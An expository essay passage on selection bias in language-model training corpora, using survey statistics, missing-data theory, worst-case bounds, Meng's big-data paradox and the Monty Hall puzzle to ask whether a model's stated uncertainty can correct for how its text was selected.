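# Can a model's uncertainty account for how its training data was selected?

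## What it means to treat training text as a selected sample

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict the next word in a corpus, a collection of documents that can run to trillions of words. Most of what the model can state about the world comes from this training. But each document exists because somebody had a reason to write it, and people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. For example, newspapers cover plane crashes but not routine landings, and business magazines profile companies that grew. The frequencies of events in a corpus therefore differ from their frequencies in the world, sometimes by a lot.

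Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. They studied it for decades before language models existed, mostly in surveys and datasets with missing data. Researchers still dispute whether a model trained on selected text can account for the selection in its stated confidence, or can only reproduce the proportions in its training documents.

### From an event to a corpus

Suppose a bakery in a small town borrows heavily, opens three branches within a year, and then closes all of them. Before a model can learn about this, someone has to notice it, write about it and publish the account. The owner, staff and bank will notice, but perhaps hardly anyone else. A bakery that took the same risk and succeeded might get an interview in a trade magazine, while the one that failed gets a paragraph in the local paper, or nothing. The page also has to stay online, and a bankrupt firm stops paying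 for its website. Then a crawler (a program that visits web pages and stores copies) has to fetch the page, and the developers' filters have to keep it. The developers' weighting determines how often the page appears in training.

Crawling, filtering and weighting leave records, so researchers have been able to measure them. Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web scans that a foundation has extended regularly since 2008. Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover an address the crawler never fetched. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compared 5.65 million hosts (roughly, websites) and found almost no correlation (-0.08) between how fully Common Crawl covers a host and how much high-quality text the host holds. If anything, the least-crawled hosts scored best. "Quality" here is an automatic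 classifier's score and does not directly measure truth, but the result is evidence against the assumption that a crawl misses mostly junk.

The best public figures on filtering come from *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of language models whose makers publish their data pipeline. They started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Rules against spam, adult sites, repetitive text and pages of extreme length, plus a classifier that kept only English, cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, of which 3.15 billion contributed to the final training mix, a little over 1 percent of the starting number. Many of the discarded documents were copies, so the share of content lost is smaller than the share of documents lost. But deduplication also discards the number of copies, which is information about how often people repeated something.

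A simple filtering rule can remove much of the text on a subject from a training set. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes every filter as having two parts: a utility function that scores a document and a selection mechanism that uses the score to decide whether to include it. The filter for one widely used corpus removed any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Later developers suggested that such lists also remove legal and medical writing.

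Weighting changes the proportions again. The Olmo 3 team trained many small models on different mixtures, measured each on a set of benchmark tasks, and used regressions to choose the mixture predicted to do best on average. Program code went from 137 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the pool to 409 billion in the mix, through repetition. Web pages about mathematics went from 34 billion to 152 billion, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks fell from 3.7 billion to 2.5 billion. These choices are sensible for building a capable model, but they were not meant to match how often anything occurs in the world.

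If each of the seven steps after the event favours successful bakeries over failed ones by only 1.5 to 1, these preferences multiply to about 17 to 1. The model learns from the corpus distribution, which is the distribution of text after all these steps.

### Survey terms, and where they strain

A survey statistician starts with a target population, the set of people or things the question is about, and draws a sample from a sampling frame, a list that stands in for that population. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) describes the errors that can follow. Coverage error arises when the frame differs from the population, either because it leaves out members (undercoverage) or because it includes outsiders (overcoverage). Nonresponse error arises when some of the chosen units do not take part and differ from those that do.

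If someone asks how often bakeries survive a fast, debt-funded expansion, the target population is every bakery that tried one. The closest equivalent to a sampling frame is the set of pages a crawler could reach. This frame has undercoverage because it misses bakeries that nobody mentioned online, and overcoverage because it includes bakeries invented in marketing blogs. Pages that a crawler finds but is not allowed to copy resemble nonresponse. For example, the crawler that collected academic papers for Olmo 3 obeyed site owners' instructions to keep out and did not bypass paywalls.

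Text written by earlier models complicates coverage. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 32.8 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English. A model-written page about bakeries may contain no new observation of any bakery and only repeat what an earlier model took from its own selected training text.

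Researchers had made the comparison with surveys before. *TED-On* (2019) adapted the survey framework to the traces people leave on online platforms. It separated measurement errors, where the record misstates something, from representation errors, where the platform's users differ from the population of interest. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a coverage bias in language models, which tend to reflect English-speaking, educated and affluent populations, and compares it to old concerns about sampling frames.

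The fit is loose, though, mainly because a corpus has no declared target population. Albalak and colleagues note that the target distribution is fairly well defined when developers train a model for one task and much less defined when they train a general-purpose one. The same corpus has to serve questions about bakeries, medieval trade and Peruvian voters, each with its own target population. A page may be one of thousands on one subject and the only one that mentions another. No single weighting of the pages can make the corpus representative for every question.

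Training text also lacks known inclusion probabilities. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) explains that in a probability survey, the frame and the known chance of drawing each unit connect the sample to its target. Visokay and colleagues could work this way because their target was pages, and Common Crawl's index lists every page in a scan. Even so, they describe the web as impossible to enumerate. A crawl index doesn't list bakeries, or most other things people ask models about. A bakery's closure may be mentioned on many pages or none, and some pages may mention many closures.

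Outsiders often cannot see the pipeline either. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose from release to release, observes that developers can say more about how they prepared a corpus without saying more about where it came from.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) describes real training corpora as convenience samples but acknowledges that its own theory assumes random draws from the target population. A larger convenience sample does not solve the selection problem. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) point out that, of the errors in the survey framework, only ordinary sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. They add that an analyst who makes no assumption about the population in effect makes the strongest one, that the sample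 suffices. They were writing about systems trained to imitate human behaviour, but both points apply here too.

### When selection can be ignored

Some selection is harmless. To identify which kinds are, statisticians classify missing data by what the selection indicator S depends on. S equals 1 when an item of the target population enters the data and 0 when it does not.

| Kind | What S depends on | Example from web text |
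| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the item | A disk fault destroys one archive file in a hundred, whatever its pages say |
| Missing at random | Only things the analyst observes | A crawler lists every address but fetches fewer .org than .com pages, choosing by lottery within each group |
| Missing not at random | The missing value itself, even given everything observed | A firm lets its website lapse because the firm failed |

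The middle row has a misleading name, since the gaps it describes follow a pattern. These gaps are manageable because the analyst can see what the pattern depends on.

The idea of ignorable selection comes from the statistician Donald Rubin. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may leave the process that caused the gaps out of the analysis altogether. For likelihood and Bayesian methods he gave two conditions: the data are missing at random, and the parameters of the missingness process are distinct from the parameters of interest. Write θ for the parameters that describe the world, such as a survival rate, and φ for those that describe how values go missing. The probability of the data in hand is the probability of the observed values together with the pattern of gaps, summed over everything the missing values might have been. If the pattern is equally probable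 whatever the missing values were, its probability comes out of the sum as a common factor:

P(observed values, pattern) = P(pattern | observed values; φ) × P(observed values; θ)

The factor containing φ stays the same as θ varies, so anyone comparing values of θ can drop it. When the pattern of missing data depends on the missing values, the factorisation fails, and ignoring the process that produced the pattern biases the answer.

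In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) warn that practitioners may take "ignorability" as a general licence to forget about the missing data. They also stress that Rubin's condition concerns the model of missingness that the analyst assumes, which may differ from the process that actually produced the gaps. Näf and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) explain in *Asymptotics of Nonparametric Estimation under general non-monotone MAR missingness* that if the assumed mechanism is missing at random, including it in the analysis or leaving it out gives the same estimate, whatever the real mechanism is. However, that estimate approaches the right value as data accumulate only if the real mechanism is also missing at random.

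Näf and Chérief-Abdellatif make two further assumptions that are common for a table with missing entries but doubtful for text. One is that no record is wholly missing, but a bakery that nobody wrote about has no record at all. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) say in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that, for wholly missing units, the notion of missing at random makes sense only with auxiliary variables. A business register that lists every bakery, whether or not anyone wrote about it, could supply those variables.

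They also assume that every case has some chance of being fully observed, a condition called positivity or overlap. An English-only filter breaks it for any event described only in Portuguese. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) makes the same point about collections of user requests to AI systems: without non-English requests or further assumptions, no reweighting of the English ones can estimate behaviour in other languages. (A finite sample may also contain no Portuguese by chance. The empty cell looks identical in both cases.)

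### A thousand firms

Survivorship bias, the error of judging from the cases that lasted, is a simple example of how selection distorts a sample. Suppose 1,000 firms tried a risky strategy and 100 survived. Writers cover each survivor with probability 0.8 and each failure with probability 0.05, and every account is accurate. On average, this produces 80 accounts of survivors and 45 of failures. A reader who counts them would find that 64 percent describe success, although only 10 percent of the firms survived. Of the 875 firms nobody wrote about, 20 survived.

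Gruber and colleagues give the general formula. For an outcome y, with x standing for whatever else the analyst knows about the case:

P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y | x) × P(S = 1 | y, x) / P(S = 1 | x)

The fraction on the right is the bias factor. It equals 1 for every outcome only when inclusion does not depend on the outcome among cases with the same x. In this example, the average probability that a firm gets an account is 125/1,000, or 0.125. The factor for survivors is therefore 0.8/0.125 = 6.4, which raises 10 percent to 64 percent. For failures it is 0.05/0.125 = 0.4, which lowers 90 percent to 36 percent.

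The correction takes one division when the probabilities are expressed as odds. The odds of success among the accounts are 80 to 45, or about 1.78. Survivors are 16 times as likely as failures to get an account (0.8/0.05). Dividing 1.78 by 16 gives about 0.111, or odds of 1 to 9, which matches the true success rate of 10 percent.

The estimate depends on the ratio of 16, which nobody can count from the accounts. If we know only that the ratio lies between 4 and 40, dividing the observed odds of survival by 4 gives a survival rate of about 31 percent, and dividing them by 40 gives about 4 percent. More accounts would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow this range. With 125 accounts, the 95 percent interval around the observed 64 percent is roughly 56 to 72 percent. With 12,500 accounts in the same proportions, that interval narrows to about 63 to 65 percent, but the range for the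 true rate is still 4 to 31 percent. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine only a range, however much data of the same kind is added. The range is still useful because it excludes 64 percent.

### Calibration and kinds of uncertainty

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true. For example, about 64 percent of the claims to which it assigns a 64 percent probability should be correct. Calibration is always relative to a set of questions. A model that gives each firm a 64 percent chance of survival is well calibrated on the firms with accounts but far too confident on the full thousand. Developers cannot detect this difference by testing on a random split of their data, because both halves went through the same selection. Calibration can also worsen if the population changes after developers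 collect the text.

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Someone who knows that 10 percent of firms survive still cannot say whether the next one will. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the survival rate is 4 percent or 31 percent. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the available inputs, and epistemic uncertainty as all the rest. The division therefore depends on which inputs are available. Someone at the table cannot predict a die roll, but could if they were able to measure every rotation.

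Many writers treat epistemic uncertainty as the part that shrinks with more training data. Gruber and colleagues object that this overlooks what they call data uncertainty, the uncertainty about how a dataset relates to the world and what happened while people were making it. The example of the firms supports this objection, because reading a hundred times as many accounts removes nearly all the sampling error but leaves the reader just as unsure about the reporting ratio. A method that measures epistemic uncertainty by how much more data would change the model could therefore report near-certainty about 64 percent. Selection also distorts the aleatoric part. The outcome's variance is 0.23 among documented firms, close to that of a coin toss, but 0.09 in the population, where the outcome is far more predictable.

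### What "account for" can mean

A model might account for selection in its internal probabilities, the weights it gives to possible answers whether or not it states them. Even if 64 percent of the accounts it was trained on described successes, such a model would put most of its weight near 10 percent when asked what share of firms survived. If it knew the reporting ratio only roughly, its weight would spread from about 4 to 31 percent.

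Truthfully reporting that selection may matter requires no number, and it is different from accounting for selection in an estimate. A model trained on essays about survivorship bias could give the standard warning and still answer 64 percent without adjusting for selection. If the model attaches the warning to every answer, readers also can't use it to tell which answers selection has distorted.

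People may also mean producing a corrected estimate. A model that receives the 125 accounts and the ratio of 16 may well do the division correctly. That would show that it can apply a formula, but not whether it would have looked for the ratio unprompted or had any good source for it. Success in one of these senses is weak evidence of success in the others, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

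### Four views

Some hold that nobody can tell from a selected sample alone how it was selected, since a different world with different reporting habits could have produced the same text, and training rewards only matching the text. Others, drawing on statistics and econometrics, hold that analysts can correct for selection if they can model how inclusion depends on the items and defend that model. A third view, more specific to language, is that the text contains information about what was left out, because people write about failure rates, unpublished studies and things usually considered too ordinary to mention. A fourth view is that the missing information must come from outside the corpus, through registers, surveys or samples collected for the purpose.

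## The view that a selected sample cannot reveal its own selection

The argument for this view starts with how developers train a language model. They give it the beginning of a passage, have it assign a probability to each possible next word, and adjust it according to the word that actually follows. They measure its error by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the word a 50 percent chance and 4.6 if it gave the word a 1 percent chance.

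### Calibrated on the wrong population

Write p for the true frequencies of the next word in the corpus and q for the model's predictions. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the average loss into two parts:

average log loss of q = entropy of p + divergence of q from p

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can lower it. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best model reproduces p exactly. But p describes only the text that was selected. If x is the context and y is the text that follows, perfect training produces P(y | x, S = 1), while a user usually wants P(y | x).

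Of the 1,000 firms in the earlier example, 100 survived and 125 are described in accounts, including 80 of the survivors. A model that predicts how each account ends has an average loss of 0.65 if it always gives survival a 64 percent chance, and 1.51 if it gives 10 percent, the true rate. Over all 1,000 firms, the 64 percent prediction would have the higher loss (0.96 against 0.33), but the training loss leaves out the 875 firms without accounts. Training would therefore move a model that started at 10 percent away from the true rate, and more accounts selected in the same way would bring it closer to 64 percent.

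Changing the loss function would not help. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, work with all strictly proper scoring rules, the measures of error that reach their minimum only when the prediction equals the distribution that produced the training sample.

The resulting model can look well calibrated in tests. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model (one that has had only next-word training) tends to be calibrated without anyone aiming for it. If a model were right only 60 percent of the time when it was 70 percent confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce its loss, and training should find such an easy change. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.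 But the theory strictly covers only the training distribution. To apply it to a question set, they assume that the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text, which does not include firms that nobody wrote about.

An advertising system shows how much calibration can depend on the population. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied a model that estimates the probability that an advertisement is relevant to a search. At the stage where the model scored the advertisements, its average calibration error was between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points. After later filters removed some advertisements, the error on the rest was about 8 points, although the model had not changed. They also proved that for calibration to carry over, the gap between outcome and score must be uncorrelated with whether an item survives the filter, among items with the same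 score.

The condition works in both directions, so it also applies to a model that is calibrated on the survivors and then used to make predictions about the whole population. For the firms, the covariance is 0.0675. Dividing it by the 0.125 chance of getting an account gives 0.54, which is the gap between 64 and 10 percent. Somani and colleagues could measure their gap because they had relevance labels for the advertisements that the filters removed, but nobody has labels for events that were never written about.

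### Different worlds, one corpus

Perhaps a cleverer reader of the same 125 accounts could work out that survivors get more coverage. The main argument against this is that quite different worlds would have produced the same accounts:

| Chance that a firm survives | Chance of an account if it survives | Chance of an account if it fails | Expected accounts of survivors, per 1,000 firms | Expected accounts of failures, per 1,000 firms |
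| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 |
| 40% | 20% | 7.5% | 80 | 45 |
| 64% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 80 | 45 |

In every row, a firm has an 8 percent chance of leaving a success story, a 4.5 percent chance of leaving a story of failure, and an 87.5 percent chance of leaving nothing. If the stories also read the same in all three worlds, any given corpus is as probable in one world as in another. A developer would therefore end up with the same model in each world.

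Bayesian reasoning doesn't solve this problem. A Bayesian multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give the data. Here that ratio is exactly 1, so someone who thought the 10 percent world twice as likely as the 64 percent world before reading the accounts will still think so afterwards, however many they read. Prior beliefs can still give a sensible answer, but the accounts add nothing to it.

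Econometricians call this a failure of identification, which they distinguish from having too little data. A larger sample would only help estimate the distribution of the accounts more precisely, and that distribution is the same in all three worlds.

### Worst-case bounds

The accounts still limit what the survival rate could be. At least 80 firms survived, because there are accounts of 80 survivors, and at least 45 failed. Each of the other 875 could have survived or failed. The true survival rate therefore lies between 80/1,000 and 955/1,000, or 8 and 95.5 percent.

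The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of reasoning into a general method. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the bound from the law of total probability:

P(success) = P(success | observed) × P(observed) + P(success | missing) × P(missing)

The data supply every term except P(success | missing), which can be anything from 0 to 1. For the firms, the lower bound is 0.64 × 0.125 = 0.08 and the upper bound is 0.08 + 0.875 = 0.955. The width of the interval equals the share of missing cases, whatever the sample size.

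The simplest missing-at-random assumption, that the missing firms resemble the observed ones, gives a single estimate of 64 percent. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible for nonexperimental data, and says that a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. Many statisticians have found the assumption-free alternative unhelpful. William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a worst-case analysis of survey nonresponse in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range may be all the evidence supports.

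The range would be wider still for most questions that people ask a language model. The calculation above uses the total number of firms that tried the strategy, 1,000, but the accounts do not include that total, and without it a reader cannot compute what share of the firms is missing. A quantity with no natural limits, such as the firms' average profit, cannot be bounded at all, because a single undocumented firm could have made or lost any amount.

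### How little selection it takes

Worst-case bounds allow for extreme selection. Real selection may usually be mild, but even mild selection can cause large errors in estimates when the population is large. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows this with an identity that takes only a few lines of algebra to derive.

Take a population of N members. Each has an outcome G and an indicator S, which is 1 if the member is in the sample. Let f be the fraction sampled. Write E for the average over the whole population. The sample mean is then E[SG]/E[S], because multiplying by S removes everyone outside the sample. Subtracting the population mean gives the error:

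error = E[SG]/E[S] − E[G] = Cov(S, G)/f

The covariance equals the correlation ρ between S and G, times their two standard deviations. Since S is only ever 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Substituting this in gives

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. This is exact for any sample, provided the recorded values are accurate. For the firms, √(0.875/0.125) is about 2.65 and σ is 0.3. An error of 0.54 then means a correlation of about 0.68, which is very strong selection.

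Nobody can compute ρ from the sample alone, because S = 1 for every member and a constant has no measurable correlation with anything. Meng also argues that if analysts could estimate ρ from the sample, they could use the identity to calculate the error and correct any biased sample without knowing anything about how it arose.

In a simple random sample ρ is not exactly zero, but its typical size is about 1/√N, which is tiny for a large population. Ordinary selection has no reason to shrink as the population grows. To see what this costs, compare the squared error from the identity, ρ²σ²(1−f)/f, with that of a random sample of m members, which is about σ²/m. The two are equal when

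m = f/(1−f) × 1/ρ²

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election, estimating ρ from a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study. Meng took the respondents whom public records confirmed as voters and compared their stated choices with the actual results in each state. The correlations centred on about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump and about zero for supporting Hillary Clinton. Meng then guessed, very roughly, that the late polls together had reached 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With f = 0.01 and ρ = −0.005, m comes to about 400. If the polls shared that correlation, their 2.3 million responses would give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 random responses.

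In a tied race, a correlation as small as −0.005 between supporting Trump and answering a poll would arise if 0.95 percent of his supporters and 1.05 percent of everyone else answered. The pooled polls would put Trump at 47.5 percent, 2.5 points too low, with a conventional margin of error of less than a tenth of a point. A single poll of 400 people with the same bias would have a margin of about 5 points, so its interval would usually include his true share.

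Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A larger sample shrinks the stated uncertainty around the wrong value without increasing the bias, much as collecting more accounts of firms narrows the reader's interval around 64 percent.

### Three surveys of vaccination

The election calculation depends on a guess about the pooled polls. A cleaner test was possible in 2021, when three online surveys asked American adults about COVID-19 vaccination while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared each survey's estimate of the share of adults with a first dose against the CDC's count.

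| Survey | Typical number of responses | Whom it could reach | Error by mid-May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Households whose phone number or email the Census Bureau had, about 81 percent of its address list | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, with tablets and internet access for those who lacked them | 4.2 points |

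The smallest survey did best, with 95 percent intervals that contained the CDC's official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and missed the official figure. In April 2021, its quarter of a million weekly responses were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10. The CDC's count also had errors, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming it was off by 5 or 10 percent, and reached broadly the same conclusions.

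All three surveys weighted their respondents to look more like the population. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and its weighted sample still underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. The Household Pulse weighted by education, age, sex and race. Its weighted sample matched the population on education and came close on race, but it still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Vaccinated people were evidently more likely to be in the sample than unvaccinated people with the same recorded characteristics, so the data were missing not at random. A demographic table of the weighted sample would not have shown this.

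Anyone comparing the two large surveys could have seen evidence that at least one was biased. In late March, their state-level estimates of the share of people willing to be vaccinated differed by 8.5 percentage points on average, although the questions were nearly identical. The comparison could not show which survey was biased, or that both were overestimating the share already vaccinated.

The same thing happened in India. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that about 25,000 weekly responses to the Facebook survey there were only as informative as 2 random ones. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people that used probability sampling was only as informative as 9. Probability sampling evidently doesn't guarantee a representative sample when people can decline to answer.

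But Yang and colleagues also found that how much selection harms an estimate depends on what is being estimated. Between February and May 2021, the American Facebook data were worth about 15 random responses for estimating the share vaccinated, about 10,000 for estimating the change in that share since the last measurement, and about 2,000 for estimating the difference between men and women. When selection stays roughly constant over time, or affects two groups about equally, subtracting one estimate from the other removes most of the bias. Even a badly selected corpus might therefore support good answers about trends and comparisons, though nobody can tell from the corpus alone whether the selection was constant.

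### Why ensembles miss a shared error

Machine-learning researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. Suppose five models, trained on the accounts of firms from different random starting points, estimate the survival rate at 62, 63, 64, 65 and 66 percent. The estimates are within 4 points of each other, but all of them are at least 52 points too high.

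The average squared error of the models exactly equals the squared error of their average prediction plus the variance of their predictions around that average. In squared percentage points, this is 2,918 = 2,916 + 2. Someone can calculate the 2 from the models' disagreement, but would have to know the true rate to learn about the 2,916.

Jiménez and colleagues argue on these grounds that the standard methods are fundamentally incomplete. Their criticism covers both ensembles and Bayesian methods that put a probability distribution over a model's internal settings. In one demonstration, they trained an ensemble on artificial data whose true curve they knew. In one region, the curve oscillated steeply and the data had almost no noise. Regularisation, the pressure towards simpler functions that developers build into training, made all the networks smooth over the oscillations in much the same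 way. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low there, and its errors were classed as noise in the data.

The same reasoning applies to selection, because models trained on the same selected text share the effects of its selection. That demonstration is not direct evidence of this, since the shared error in it came from regularisation. Jiménez and colleagues list a difference between the training distribution and the one a model is later used on as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty. Training each model on a different random part of the corpus would not help, since every part went through the same selection.

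A recent result about model size does not solve this problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide a model's avoidable loss into a "visible" part, which averaging an ensemble recovers, and an "invisible" part that remains. Across 72 comparisons of public models, the visible share grew with size, so disagreement among an ensemble's members gives a fuller picture of the uncertainty in larger models. However, neither part includes the error due to selection, because they define avoidable loss relative to the true distribution of the next token. A model with no avoidable loss would predict text perfectly and still put the firms' survival rate at 64 percent.

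Combining models from different companies adds some variety, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial agreement between models when both were wrong, especially between more accurate models.

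*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions. That figure exaggerates the models' similarity, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. Three models that answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Better evidence of similarity is that all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 points on average. Spiro lists overlapping training text, similar tuning and similar architectures as possible causes. None of these studies separates selection from other reasons models might share a mistake.

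Averaging does little to reduce a shared bias, whatever its cause. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgments reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the panel is nearly as biased as a single member. But the random noise in the average falls to 29 percent of one member's, which makes the panel look much more precise.

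### How far the argument reaches

These results are correct, but they concern what data can establish without further assumptions, and in practice everyone makes some. For example, adding the earlier assumption that survivors are between 4 and 40 times as likely as failures to get an account narrows the worst-case range from 8–95.5 percent to about 8–31 percent. Economists who correct for selection, for instance with James Heckman's method, also rely on assumptions about how cases enter the data. The negative view is right that such assumptions can't come from the 125 accounts, but it doesn't follow that they must be arbitrary.

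The example with three worlds also treats the accounts as the whole corpus. A real corpus might contain bankruptcy statistics, and perhaps journalists' complaints that failed owners never return their calls. A world where 64 percent of firms survive could produce the same corpus as one where 10 percent do only if both had the same bankruptcy statistics, which would have to be badly wrong in at least one of them. Such a world is possible, so the strict result stands, but most people would consider it unlikely. The argument is therefore much stronger for a narrow sample than for a broad corpus, where some of the text may be evidence about how the rest came to exist.

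The log-loss argument also has a gap, because training concerns the next words in a particular context. After the opening of a magazine profile, the best prediction may well be that the firm survived. After "the share of these firms that survived was", the best prediction may be "10 percent", if that is how such sentences usually end. A single model can make both predictions and minimise its loss on both. The argument does not show which prediction will shape the model's answer to a user's question. Developers also tune their models for other objectives after pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this tuning tends to break the calibration that next-word training produces, so a theorem about the best next-word predictor only loosely describes the models people use.

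Meng's identity needs a defined, finite population in which every member has a value. Elections and vaccination campaigns have such a population, but a general corpus does not, so its ρ is undefined until someone asks a specific question. Even then, ρ varies with the question. In the same survey, selection was negatively correlated with support for Trump but almost uncorrelated with support for Clinton. It therefore makes no sense to say that a corpus of trillions of words is equivalent to some number of random ones. Meng extends the identity to weighted averages, which could perhaps handle a firm that appears on hundreds of pages, but not invented firms, which were never in the population.

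Selection also matters less when almost nothing is missing. The width of Manski's bound is the missing share, so if a corpus accurately covers 99 percent of a population, the true rate of any trait in that population is known to within one percentage point. Text about national elections or chemical elements probably comes close to this, but text about small bakeries that borrowed too much does not.

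## The view that selection can be corrected when its mechanism is modelled

An analyst who knows how a sample was selected can often correct the bias. In the earlier example, dividing the odds of survival among the 125 accounts by 16 turned 64 percent back into the true 10 percent, but nobody could have worked out the 16 from the accounts alone. Statisticians and econometricians who model selection accept this, and try to work out how much an analyst has to know about the process and whether other data can supply some of that knowledge.

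### Monty Hall and the host's rule

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat and offers a switch. Suppose the contestant picked door 1 and the host opened door 3. Switching wins two times in three if the host chooses at random whenever both of the other doors hide goats. Switching looks pointless if the contestant just crosses out door 3 and treats the remaining doors as equally likely, as they were at the start.

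Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, explain the mistake. The contestant has learned that the host opened door 3, which is more than learning that door 3 hides a goat. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, the host could have opened either of the others. Write q for the chance that the host picks door 3 in that case. Then

P(car behind door 1 | host opens door 3) = q / (1 + q)

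This probability is 1/3 when q = 1/2, and it reaches the naive answer of 1/2 only when q = 1. If the host instead doesn't know where the car is, opens door 3 at random and happens to reveal a goat, the naive answer is right, and doors 1 and 2 are equally likely to hide the car. The contestant sees the same thing with either host, but the probabilities differ because the hosts follow different rules.

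A message rules out some states of the world and leaves others. Crossing out the excluded states and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the right answer only if each remaining state would have produced that message with equal probability. This general condition is called coarsening at random. When it fails, one also has to condition on the protocol, the rule that turns states into messages. Missing at random is a special case, in which the message gives either the full value or nothing.

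In Monty Hall, the condition fails whatever q is, so the naive answer is wrong for at least one message. The two possible messages, "door 1 or 2" and "door 1 or 3", overlap at door 1. The naive answer is right for the first message only if q = 1. But then the host never opens door 2 when the car is behind door 1, so opening door 2 proves that the car is behind door 3, and the naive answer is wrong for the second message. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition also fails for any two overlapping messages that both occur, unless the overlap is certain or impossible. The condition is guaranteed for every set of probabilities only when the possible messages don't overlap.

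In ordinary text, several statements are often true of the same situation. Suppose a firm's annual report opens with "revenue grew". Both profitable and loss-making firms can truthfully write this, but a profitable firm would often prefer to open with its profits. If half of the firms with growing revenue are profitable, and these open with revenue 20 percent of the time while the others always do, then the chance that this firm is profitable is 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent. A reader who considers only the fact that revenue grew would estimate 50 percent.

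No one can test the condition from the messages alone. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem showing that for any pattern of messages, some mechanism that satisfies the condition could have produced it. They add that this mechanism may have to give zero probability to states that people consider possible. Background knowledge can therefore refute the assumption.

Someone who knows the protocol can also learn from the absence of an account. A reader with a list of the 1,000 firms, and the rates at which survivors and failures get accounts, could work out that an undocumented firm has about a 2 percent chance of having survived. This estimate is much more useful than the worst-case range.

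### Updating when nobody knows the rule

van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Probability Updating*, worked out how to update without knowing the protocol, by preparing for the one that makes prediction hardest. In their example, someone rolls a fair die out of sight and truthfully announces either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6". On a roll of 3 or 4 both announcements are true, and the speaker chooses. Most people who hear the first announcement would give each of its four numbers a probability of 1/4. The cautious rule gives 1 and 2 a third each, and 3 and 4 a sixth each.

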